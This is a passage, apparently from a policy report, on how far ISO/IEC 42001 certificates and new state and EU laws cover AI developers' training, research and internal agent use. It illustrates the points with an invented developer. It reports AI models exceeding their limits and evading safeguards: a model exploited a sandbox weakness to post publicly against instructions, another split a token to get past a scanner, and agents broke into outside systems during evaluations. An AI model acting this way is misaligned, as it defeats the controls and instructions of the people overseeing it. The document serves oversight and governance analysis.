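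A.9.4 also concerns how people use a system, which suits a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to speed up a set of tests, and the agent switches off a security scanner to do it. The engineer used the agent as intended, so Larkfield could claim conformity with A.9.4. An auditor could reply that the agent did not operate according to its documentation, but only if the documentation prohibited switching off scanners.

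Larkfield therefore needs a list of things the agent may not do, and technical limits that enforce it. Charnock and colleagues give examples of uses a developer might prohibit, including putting code into production without human involvement, unsupervised access to customer data and changing the model's own weights. An auditor can then check the logs for breaches of the list. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a list in this form.

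Larkfield also writes the documentation that it has to follow. If a manager wants the agent to start designing experiments, the company can extend the intended use the same day. A hospital that bought its AI system from a supplier can't rewrite the supplier's instructions so easily. Larkfield's process under A.9.2 could slow it down by requiring a risk assessment before each extension, but Larkfield would have to write that requirement too.

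### AI research in the impact assessment

An internal research agent affects the public mainly through the models it helps to build. But its impact assessment has to consider the context in which the agent is deployed, which is Larkfield itself. The company could write a one-page assessment that names its engineers as the affected group and notes that the agent saves them time.

A careful assessment would go further, since clause 6.1.4 also covers consequences for societies. According to Charnock and colleagues, a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of later models. Human oversight can also weaken even if the model behaves well. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck as staff and agents produced more code. If Larkfield responded to the same problem by reviewing less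 code, the customers of its next model could bear the consequences.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for effects of this kind, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. The metrics are meant to help show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether oversight can keep pace. Anthropic now publishes some comparable figures. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The company warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of staff time without much computation.

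Even good data might not give a clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If evaluators with extensive access to internal data can't settle that, a certification auditor probably can't either. The auditor could check whether Larkfield had considered the effects of automated research, but no control mentions them.

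### Who outside the company would hear of an incident

Only Larkfield's own engineers use its internal agent. A.8.4 covers communicating incidents to users, so Larkfield could satisfy it with a message on the company's chat system. If the agent copied unreleased model weights to an outside server, A.8.4 would not require Larkfield to tell its customers, because they had never used the agent.

Companies don't have to publish their impact assessments either. Clause 6.1.4 lets a company share the results with relevant interested parties where appropriate, but the company decides who those parties are. An engineer who thinks Larkfield should disclose an incident could use the reporting process under A.3.3, but Larkfield designs that process and could keep it entirely internal. California separately requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments of internal model use and send the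 summaries to the state.

Larkfield could write a better plan than A.8.4 requires. It could promise to tell any organization whose systems an agent had entered, and to tell a named government agency if an agent had escaped monitoring or copied model weights.

### Apollo Research's recommendations

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommended governing internal deployment with several layers of measures, so that one might stop what another missed. They drew on the rules for other hazardous work, especially with biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Organizations in those fields assess risks, share safety-critical information with selected parties and restrict internal access.

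Under their proposals, a company would test a highly advanced system for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, before using it internally. Access to the system would be tiered by need and possibly security clearance. An oversight board and a dedicated team would supervise decisions about internal deployment. Before deployment, the company would write a system card describing the system's capabilities and safety tests, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also plan with governments for emergencies that the other measures failed to prevent.

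Larkfield could include several of these measures in its AI management system under a plain reading of ISO/IEC 42001. The scheming test could be a pre-deployment requirement under A.6.2.5, and the access tiers could be part of its process for responsible use under A.9.2. The board fits naturally under Clause 5.3, which covers responsibilities and authorities. Outside audits under the standard would then make it harder for Larkfield to let the board lapse. Emergency planning with a government has no counterpart in the controls on use or deployment, so Larkfield would have to add its own control for it.

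Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because small, specialized ones rarely pose severe risks inside a company. They mention models that monitor other models as one exception. Larkfield's monitor may be a small model that nobody thinks of as dangerous, but if it stops working, the coding agent is unsupervised. The A.9 controls also apply to the monitor, because it is an AI system that Larkfield uses.

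### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues address the narrower question of what a developer should tell others about its internal models. Unlike Stix and colleagues, who cover only systems reserved for the developer, they include any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. Their definition is closer to the A.9 controls, which depend on how an organization uses a system rather than whether it has released that system.

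They sort their proposed disclosures into four categories. The table matches each category to the nearest controls.

| Category | Examples of disclosures | Nearest controls | What the controls leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from released ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing used to run them | A.6.2.4, verification and validation; A.4.5, computing resources | Which abilities to test; whether to compare internal and released models |
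| Usage | Tasks; how long agents work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | A.9.2 and A.9.4, processes and intended use; A.6.2.8, event logs | How long an agent may work alone; how much an expert must review |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; results of misalignment tests | A.6.2.5, deployment; A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Whether anyone tries to fool the monitor |
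| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to concerning behaviour | A.9.2 and A.9.3, responsible use; A.3.3, reporting of concerns; A.8.4, incidents | Which uses to prohibit; whether to tell anyone except users |

If its agents were in scope, Larkfield would have relevant records in every row. But the controls mostly create records for the company and its auditor, while the paper's proposals would give some of that information to regulators and the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. To limit the burden, developers could start by reporting four things: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of released models, which safety measures are in place, which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, and how much of the training pipeline experts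 review.

There are reasonable objections to requiring companies to publish this information. Details of a monitor could help someone evade it, and news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. A company that must publish what it finds may also look less hard for problems. Charnock and colleagues' main solution is for companies to publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This example supports giving experts confidential access, but it doesn't show that the public summaries would be informative.

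The paper also acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's report. Certification could help a little. If Larkfield claimed publicly that engineers had reviewed 95% of changes to its training pipeline, an auditor who already had access to the logs could check that figure against them. But Larkfield would first have to make the accuracy of its published figures part of its management system, since the controls on internal use do not require this.

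### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's account of 20 July is a good test of these controls because the company was already taking many of the precautions they call for. It had evaluated the long-running model before deployment, limited access to it and monitored its use, but the model still behaved in ways the evaluations had missed.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which call for a submission on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted its work.

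In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. In its comments to the user, it described this as a way around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to keep to its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its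 machine. OpenAI then restored limited access.

If OpenAI's internal use had been within the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, A.6.2.5 would have required a deployment plan and a check that the model met the company's requirements. OpenAI would probably have used its existing evaluations for that check, and they did not test for these failures. The control would have been more useful the second time, when OpenAI could have used the replayed cases as requirements for restoring access.

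A.6.2.6 would have required monitoring, but not any particular kind. A monitor that checked each action separately might well have satisfied an auditor in the spring, when few people had seen a model spread a prohibited act over several steps that each looked harmless. With hindsight, an auditor could ask any developer whether its monitor reviews whole sessions.

Event logs under A.6.2.8 look more valuable. Without detailed records of the earlier sessions, OpenAI could hardly have replayed them, and even with records it could reconstruct the environments only imperfectly. With the logs, an auditor could also easily have raised a finding about the GitHub post under A.9.4, as long as OpenAI had documented "post only to Slack" as a limit on the model's use. If that instruction existed only in a prompt, OpenAI could argue that staff had used the model as intended and the model had failed to follow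 a request.

The user who saw the comment about the scanner might have been the first person able to report a concern. Control A.3.3 would have required a process for doing so, but a busy engineer whose task was going well might not have used it. None of these controls would have required OpenAI to pause access.

The GitHub post also affected people outside the company. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting submissions cite the post. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The post did no harm and probably helped the contest. If the model had posted a customer's data, closing the page might not have undone the damage, and A.8.4 would not have required OpenAI to warn the customer, because the customer was not a user of the internal model.

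OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The two reports are consistent because those agents were running in a cyber evaluation, not doing everyday work for staff. If OpenAI had certified only the everyday work, its auditor could have reviewed a careful pause and a successful redeployment that summer without examining the evaluation that led to the attack.

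## What certification bodies check and what developers' certificates cover

An auditor examines the scope that the client and the certification body agreed on before the audit. Under Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, a signed agreement sets out the scope, timing and deliverables before any audit work starts. Schellman, an American audit firm, has certified both Anthropic and IBM under ISO/IEC 42001. By the time Schellman's auditors begin, a client has normally decided whether the audit will cover its training runs, research and internal use of models.

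### From application to certificate

Sigman and Miller, who work for Schellman and the consultancy risk3sixty, say the scope is chosen in an advisory phase, before the client implements anything or prepares for the audit. The client then applies for certification and states the scope it wants. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, requires them to review the application, work out the audit time and choose auditors with suitable skills.

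The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents and check that the client is ready. At Larkfield, the invented developer, they would read the scope, the AI policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, and ask whether internal audits and management reviews had started. In stage 2, they look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. For example, they might take Larkfield's procedure for approving new kinds of agent work, pick six approvals from the last quarter and compare each with the event logs.

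Auditors can be stricter than the text of the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organization decide when to assess impacts, but *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026), written for Schellman, says organizations should complete an impact assessment before the official risk assessment. Manimbo and Sigman also expect a client to log its risks in a register and show the register to the auditor. If Larkfield's pretraining team were in scope, an auditor who took this view could object to a first impact assessment done a month before release.

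Before the certification body will issue a certificate, the client must resolve any major nonconformities the auditors find and have an accepted plan for any minor ones. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each yearly surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit and can last two to more than five days, depending on how many people are in scope. That implies roughly six to more than fifteen days for the initial audit.

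Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* adds that surveillance audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit follows in the fourth year. The shorter surveillance audits therefore give less attention to the rules on scope in clause 4 and on the statement of applicability in clause 6. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does require them to review changes at the client, and this should reveal the growing use of Larkfield's internal agents if the person answering the auditor's questions remembers to mention it.

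### Audit time and the auditors' skills

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, in addition to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). It has sections on the scope of certification, auditors' technical competence, outside technical experts and access to the client's documents. An annex on audit time is binding and is followed by nine pages of worked examples. The annex with a certificate template is only guidance.

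ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. That knowledge would help in auditing a chatbot or a hiring tool. Someone auditing a training run also needs to know what a checkpoint is, who might copy one, and how a model can get out of a test environment. A certification body could bring in a technical expert, but it would have little reason to if the certification scope mentioned only a chatbot.

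In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the English accountants' institute, calls ISO/IEC 42006 a helpful tool for addressing some of the problems with the quality of AI audits, but notes that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. Two of the best-known ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, announced by Anthropic in January 2025 and Microsoft in March, predate the publication of ISO/IEC 42006. The auditors who issued them could not have used the published edition, though later surveillance audits may have.

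Audit time grows with the number of people in scope, so a broader scope costs more. Suppose Larkfield's product team has 80 people and its other three teams have 400. Including everyone would require more audit days and interviews, and would take more engineers away from their work. Larkfield might think this worthwhile if a large customer asked about research, but few customers will.

### What a sample can miss

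Auditors read a sample of a client's records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client this at the closing meeting and explain that sampling leaves some uncertainty in their findings. The amount of uncertainty depends on how they choose the sample.

Suppose Larkfield ran 400 evaluations last year, and in four of them an agent reached the internet without permission. An auditor who picks 20 of the 400 at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four. But if all four were among 40 evaluations of hacking ability, and the auditor picks her 20 at random from those 40, the chance is about 95%.

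The second auditor does no more work than the first, but she knows which tests are dangerous. She still has to recognize the problem, which may take up three lines in a log of many thousands. If Larkfield deletes research logs after a month and has justified doing so, she can read only the last month of logs.

Auditors arrive months after most events. They also read the results of a client's tests instead of running the tests themselves, so if a model behaves badly in a way nobody tested for, that behavior won't appear in the evidence.

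### When a client leaves out a risky activity

Suppose Larkfield applies for a certificate that covers only its API and its assistant. The auditor knows from the news that the company trains its own models and tests their hacking ability. He can ask how Larkfield considered that work before it set the scope, and how the product team checks the models it receives. If the answers are poor, he can raise a finding about the process, but he will have trouble raising one about leaving the work out of the scope, because that breaks no requirement. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* says organizations can scope their certification "as they see fit".

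The auditor has more power over how Larkfield describes its choice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to state the certified activities, products and services without being misleading or ambiguous. If the auditors had visited only the product team, the certificate could not describe its scope as "Artificial intelligence at Larkfield". It could use "Provision of the Larkfield API and the Larkfield assistant", which is narrow but accurate.

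The same standard requires the certification body's contract to forbid clients from implying that the certificate applies to activities outside its scope, or that the body has certified a product. Larkfield could not put the certification mark on a page about the safety of its pretraining. It would be harder to object if Larkfield put the mark at the foot of every page on its website, next to the words "ISO 42001 certified", even though many readers will assume that the certificate covers the whole company.

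An auditor also can't help the client write a better scope. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, reproduces ISO/IEC 42006's conflict-of-interest rules. They forbid a certification body to give company-specific advice as a consultancy service or to recommend specific solutions for a client's AI management system. The auditor can tell Larkfield that its wording is ambiguous, but he would risk breaking these rules if he proposed a plan for including the research team. The rules make sense because an auditor who designs a system will later have to judge his own work.

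A certification body could refuse to audit Larkfield, but Larkfield would probably find another body, since it pays for the audit and its narrow scope breaks no rule. Schellman has an independent committee to protect its impartiality, in line with ISO/IEC 17021-1. But impartiality means judging the client's system fairly against ISO/IEC 42001, and it doesn't oblige Schellman to demand a wider scope.

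If Larkfield got its certificate, the auditors would have no reason to visit the pretraining cluster, read the research team's risk assessments or open the logs of the internal agents. They would probably not see test results the research team had not shared.

### Why scopes follow customers

Schellman writes in *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) that, in its experience, organizations generally scope their ISO certifications around customer-facing systems and services, because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate. It adds that organizations can choose a broader scope. This is one firm's impression of all its ISO work, and it comes without numbers. But Schellman has seen far more scope statements than most people and has no obvious motive to understate how much its clients' certificates cover.

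Schellman also expects the scope to include the client's role. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI as AI producers, because they design, build or train AI. A producer that also sells access to its model is an AI provider as well.

Schellman suggests that companies that are both customers and providers of AI concentrate on the provider role, because their own customers care most about the system they deal with directly. It argues that the supplier controls in A.10 would cover the company's relationship with the firm it buys AI from. This makes sense for a software company that builds on someone else's model, but it works badly for Larkfield's internal agents, which Larkfield built itself, leaving no outside supplier for A.10 to cover. If Larkfield followed the advice and left out its role as a user, the controls on internal use might receive little attention.

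Manimbo and Sigman say these choices produce a "very explicit scope" that includes the client's role, the context and function that the AI supports, and the names of the AI systems and components. If so, a certificate and its supporting documents should usually show whether a released product is in scope. Unreleased models are harder to name. Larkfield could list its current assistant in January and start training the next model in March, when that model might not have a name yet.

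### Published scopes of AI developers

CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It says the AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates cover "parts of their AI operations". The table shows how four developers publicly describe the scope of their certification. These descriptions come from their announcements and web pages, and may be broader or narrower than the certificates.

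| Holder | Issuer and date | Scope as the company describes it | Training | Research | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman, announced January 2025 | "our AI management system" | No scope given | No scope given | No scope given |
| IBM | Schellman | "IBM Granite language models" | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Microsoft | Mastermind, announced March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Not named | Not named | Not named |
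| Microsoft | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI | No issuer or date on its security page | "consumer and business AI products and models" | Not named, but suggested by the producer role | Not named | Not named |

None of these descriptions mentions a training run, a research project or the company's own use of its models. The certificates may still cover them. Companies write announcements for customers, who want to know whether the product they buy is covered, and a scope that names a product can include much of the work behind it. How much depends on what the product is and who made it.

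IBM's certificate is the most likely to cover training. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist write that the certification applies to the Granite language models, which IBM trains and releases publicly for download. Because the product is the model, the management system has little to cover besides how IBM makes, tests and releases it. They also describe a system that tracks the sources and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, which is the kind of record A.7 calls for.

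It is unclear whether a Granite experiment that IBM never releases counts as one of the Granite language models the certificate covers. The certificate also may not cover IBM staff's use of a model to write IBM's software, because those staff are users and the announcement is about IBM as a developer. Gauthier and Leist report that the process took under three months and ended with no nonconformities, a finding that applies only to what the auditors examined. They present IBM's stress tests and the digital signatures on its models as going beyond what certification requires.

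Microsoft's certificates give much weaker evidence about training. Bell (2025) writes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that an independent third party validated how Microsoft manages risks from the "continuous development, deployment, and operation" of Copilot and Copilot Chat. "Development" could equally mean training a model or building an assistant around an existing model, with search functions, filters and links to a customer's documents.

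Microsoft announced the other certificate for its security assistant and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use many models. According to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, these include OpenAI's models. Microsoft can manage how it selects, hosts and monitors the models, but it doesn't run OpenAI's management system. An auditor could ask what Microsoft knows about OpenAI's training, because Schellman regards producers as part of a provider's supply chain and expects the provider to ensure their practices are trustworthy. The auditor would then be reviewing OpenAI's answers about its training without auditing the training itself.

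Public descriptions can be more precise. Oracle announced that Schellman had certified several separate AI management systems, and it listed each service in its cloud system, including generative AI, speech and vision. For its health services, it also gave its roles as AI provider and AI producer. This shows that Oracle's work as a producer of health AI is in scope, but not which training runs are. Frontier developers could publish the same information with little extra work, since they have already written it for the auditor.

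All the companies here are American, so their announcements say little about how developers in China or Europe write scopes.

### OpenAI's different lists

OpenAI's public pages are inconsistent about whether it holds the certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which enterprise products are in scope for SOC 2 (an American type of audit report on security and related controls), ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. In November 2026, the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers can request compliance documents, still listed four other ISO certifications but not ISO/IEC 42001.

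In October, however, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page carried an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge. According to the page, the company maintains an AI management system under the standard for its "consumer and business AI products and models" and acts as both producer and provider.

Outside indexes disagree as well. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT* (2026) states that OpenAI had no ISO/IEC 42001 attestation as of May. Another index marks OpenAI's certification as verified on 10 June and cites OpenAI's trust portal. Both could be right if OpenAI received the certificate between those dates, or one may be wrong.

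OpenAI probably holds a certificate. The missing column in July is weak evidence against it, because the same page also lacks columns for ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018, and OpenAI's trust portal lists both. Displaying a false certification badge to business customers would also risk legal trouble and embarrassment for very little gain. But the security page names no certification body, so it doesn't show whether the certificate is accredited. Its text also refers to maintaining a management system, while the entry for ISO/IEC 27001 refers to maintaining certifications.

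If the wording on the security page matches the certificate, OpenAI's scope is broader than a list of applications. It includes models, and one of the roles it lists is producer, an organization that designs, trains and tests AI, so training a model for ChatGPT would be hard to exclude. The words "consumer and business" give less support for including research, because a model that OpenAI built only for internal experiments is neither. The roles don't include customer or user, so the use of agents by OpenAI's own staff is not clearly covered.

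The July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face involved both a commercial model and an internal research model, so it straddles this boundary. If the same scope had applied then, the test of the commercial model would probably have been in scope as a producer's work. OpenAI could have argued that the research model was out of scope, even though agents running on both models took part in the same attack. An auditor would have had good grounds to reply that a shared test environment can't be only partly covered by a management system, but the one-sentence scope wouldn't have settled the dispute.

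### Anthropic's certificate and the evaluation incidents

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during evaluations. These facts alone don't show that the certificate was worthless or that the auditors missed something. Either conclusion would require more information, starting with whether Anthropic still held the certificate.

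Anthropic (2025) reported on 13 January that Schellman had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body. With the usual three-year term, the certificate would run until about January 2028 if Anthropic passed its surveillance audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025. An Anthropic help page still listed the certification on 23 July 2026, a week before the disclosure, and also listed it in late November.

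The certificate was therefore very probably valid when the incidents happened, although the evidence is the company's own help page. Schellman, which issued the certificate, is a better source. Anyone can search its *ISO Certificate Directory* for a client by name, and its policy is to show suspensions there. A suspended certificate is invalid until Schellman lifts the suspension.

Anthropic's announcement and help page give different impressions of the certificate's scope, and neither is a scope statement. The announcement refers to "our AI systems" without any limit, and its list of key elements includes rigorous testing and monitoring, which a reader could easily take to include evaluations of hacking ability. The help page lists the certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends readers with questions about consumer products to another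 article. That could suggest a narrower scope or just reflect which customers ask about certificates.

Anthropic's announcement directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks what a particular client's certificate covers and whether it is in force, with exceptions for reasons such as security. What a reader could work out about the cyber evaluations would depend on how many of the documents she had:

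| Documents | What they would tell her about the evaluations |
|---|---|
| Announcement and help page | Anthropic passed an audit of an AI management system; the evaluations may or may not have been part of it |
| Scope statement as well | Whether the system covered development and testing, or only the provision of products |
| Statement of applicability as well | Which controls on testing and suppliers Anthropic had included, and perhaps whether it had added one on internet access |
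| Audit report and internal records as well | Whether the auditors had looked at any cyber evaluations, and what they found |

With only the announcement and help page, she can't treat the incidents as a failure of the certified system, because they may have happened outside it. She also can't credit the certificate for how Anthropic responded to them.

The scope statement would narrow this down considerably. If it covered only "the provision of Claude to customers", the evaluations would be outside and the certificate would have no bearing on them. If it covered "the development and provision of Claude models", the tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 would be inside, since testing is part of developing a model. The third model was an internal research model, so its status would depend on whether Anthropic counted it as a Claude model under development. (Both wordings are invented.)

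If the evaluations were in scope, the statement of applicability would be the more useful document. It should include the A.10 controls, because an outside firm built the test environments. If it also included a control of Anthropic's own, such as "no evaluation has internet access unless the security team approves it", the incidents would have broken a written rule. If it didn't, a reader could ask why the risk assessment had not led to such a control. Companies often share this document only with customers, and sometimes only under a confidentiality agreement.

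Even with both documents, she could not tell whether the auditors had done their job badly. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the first surveillance audit within 12 months of certification and at least one in each calendar year until recertification. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July began in April, but Anthropic learned of them only through its own review in July. An auditor who visited in May would have found no incident report, and a sample of test records would very probably have missed the affected runs.

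The next audit after the disclosure would be a fairer test. If the evaluations were in scope, the auditors should ask for the record of the nonconformity, the cause Anthropic identified and evidence that the new checks work. They should also ask why Anthropic's first explanation changed. If the evaluations were out of scope, the auditors could still ask whether Anthropic had reconsidered the boundary, since three break-ins are the kind of internal issue that clause 4.1 requires a company to consider.

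Someone who didn't want to wait could complain to Schellman, which promises to investigate complaints about itself promptly and keep the complainant informed. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also allows short-notice audits to investigate complaints about clients. But Schellman does not make complaints against its clients public unless a court requires it. Anyone else would learn the outcome only if Schellman suspended the certificate and the directory showed it, or if Anthropic chose to publish it.

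## Laws and scope rules that could bring these activities in

A certification body can't make Larkfield, the invented developer, put more of its work in scope, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no rule requiring this. Several new laws on frontier AI apply to a developer's internal work, and some of their duties begin before a model has any customers. None of them requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but they can still influence what a company certifies.

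### How a law enters the scoping decision

In a note on clause 4.1, ISO/IEC lists "applicable legal requirements" among the external issues that a company may have to consider, along with regulators' guidelines and decisions on how to interpret or enforce the law. A state that regulates the company would also be an interested party under clause 4.2. If California requires Larkfield to manage the risks of its internal agents, Larkfield's managers can't properly set the scope without considering that duty.

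This binds them only loosely, because the company still chooses which requirements to address through the AI management system. Larkfield could write that its safety team handles the California law under a separate policy, and an auditor would have little reason to object if that were true. The AI policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements, but if "the organization" is only the product division, its head could argue that the duties on internal use fall on the rest of the company.

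A law makes it harder to leave the work out of scope without thinking about it. An auditor can name the statute and ask how the managers considered it. If they never did, the auditor can raise a nonconformity against clause 4.3. Larkfield could then discuss the statute, keep the same scope and close the finding.

Another note to clause 4.1 says that legal requirements specific to AI can also inform the roles a company claims. A company that counts as a frontier developer under California law would have trouble convincing its auditor that it is only an AI provider.

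### California: internal use as a trigger

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

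Different events trigger different duties:

- *Qualifying as a large frontier developer.* The company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- *Deciding to use a model "extensively internally".* The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of this decision.
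- *The passing of three months.* The company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it has set another reasonable schedule.
- *Discovering a critical safety incident.* Any frontier developer must report it within 15 days.
- *Making a new model available to third parties.* Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report.

The law doesn't define "extensively". At Larkfield, a researcher's checkpoint that thirty colleagues are using by the second week might or might not qualify.

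Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that some legal texts on AI explicitly include internal use in their definitions of deployment. California, by contrast, limits "deploy" to third parties and addresses internal use separately. A model that never leaves the company therefore needs no public transparency report, and the summaries companies send to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

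Capability research does not trigger any separate obligations. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, but it need not describe how the company prevents those tests from harming others. Such harm could still count as a catastrophic risk, since the definition covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

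Most kinds of critical safety incident also require death, injury or harm on that scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face met this description, because the agents got around OpenAI's isolation during a test of hacking ability, but not necessarily by deception.

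SB 53 also affects how a company can describe its certificate. The framework must explain the company's approach to incorporating international standards, and a large developer may not make materially misleading statements about how it implements the framework. Larkfield could break this rule if it cited its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it manages the risks of internal agents when the certificate covered only its API. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but Larkfield would have to explain why it overlooked the certificate's scope.

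### New York and Illinois

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. All three require a framework, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's triggers are therefore probably close to California's, although small differences in wording could matter for internal use.

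Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, it covers anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model, if some of the company's development, deployment or operation of the model takes place in Illinois. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's wording on unreleased weights and internal use. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarizes the version both chambers passed, still lists the risks from internal use among the framework's contents.

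Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own disclosures to independent verification.

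The Illinois audit requirement depends on the company's size and the date, not on a model release or a scope statement. The audit checks compliance with the framework requirements, so Larkfield could not exclude its internal agents from it, as it could from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But Larkfield would still write the framework, so the auditor might find it fully compliant even if its rules on internal use were weak.

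### The European Union: research exclusions and a compute threshold

The EU AI Act mainly regulates what companies place on the European market or put into service there, and two exclusions keep most research before that point outside it. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

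Larkfield's short-lived experimental models would probably fit Article 2(6), as long as nobody also used them to write production code. A test that reached the internet by mistake is harder to classify. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suggests a deliberate trial. The exclusion might therefore still apply to an accidental one, though computer intrusion laws would apply too.

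Article 52 can apply well before a model is released. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Recital 112, developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. However, the Act defines a provider as a company that places its model on the market, so a developer that intended to keep a model entirely in-house could argue that the duty did not apply.

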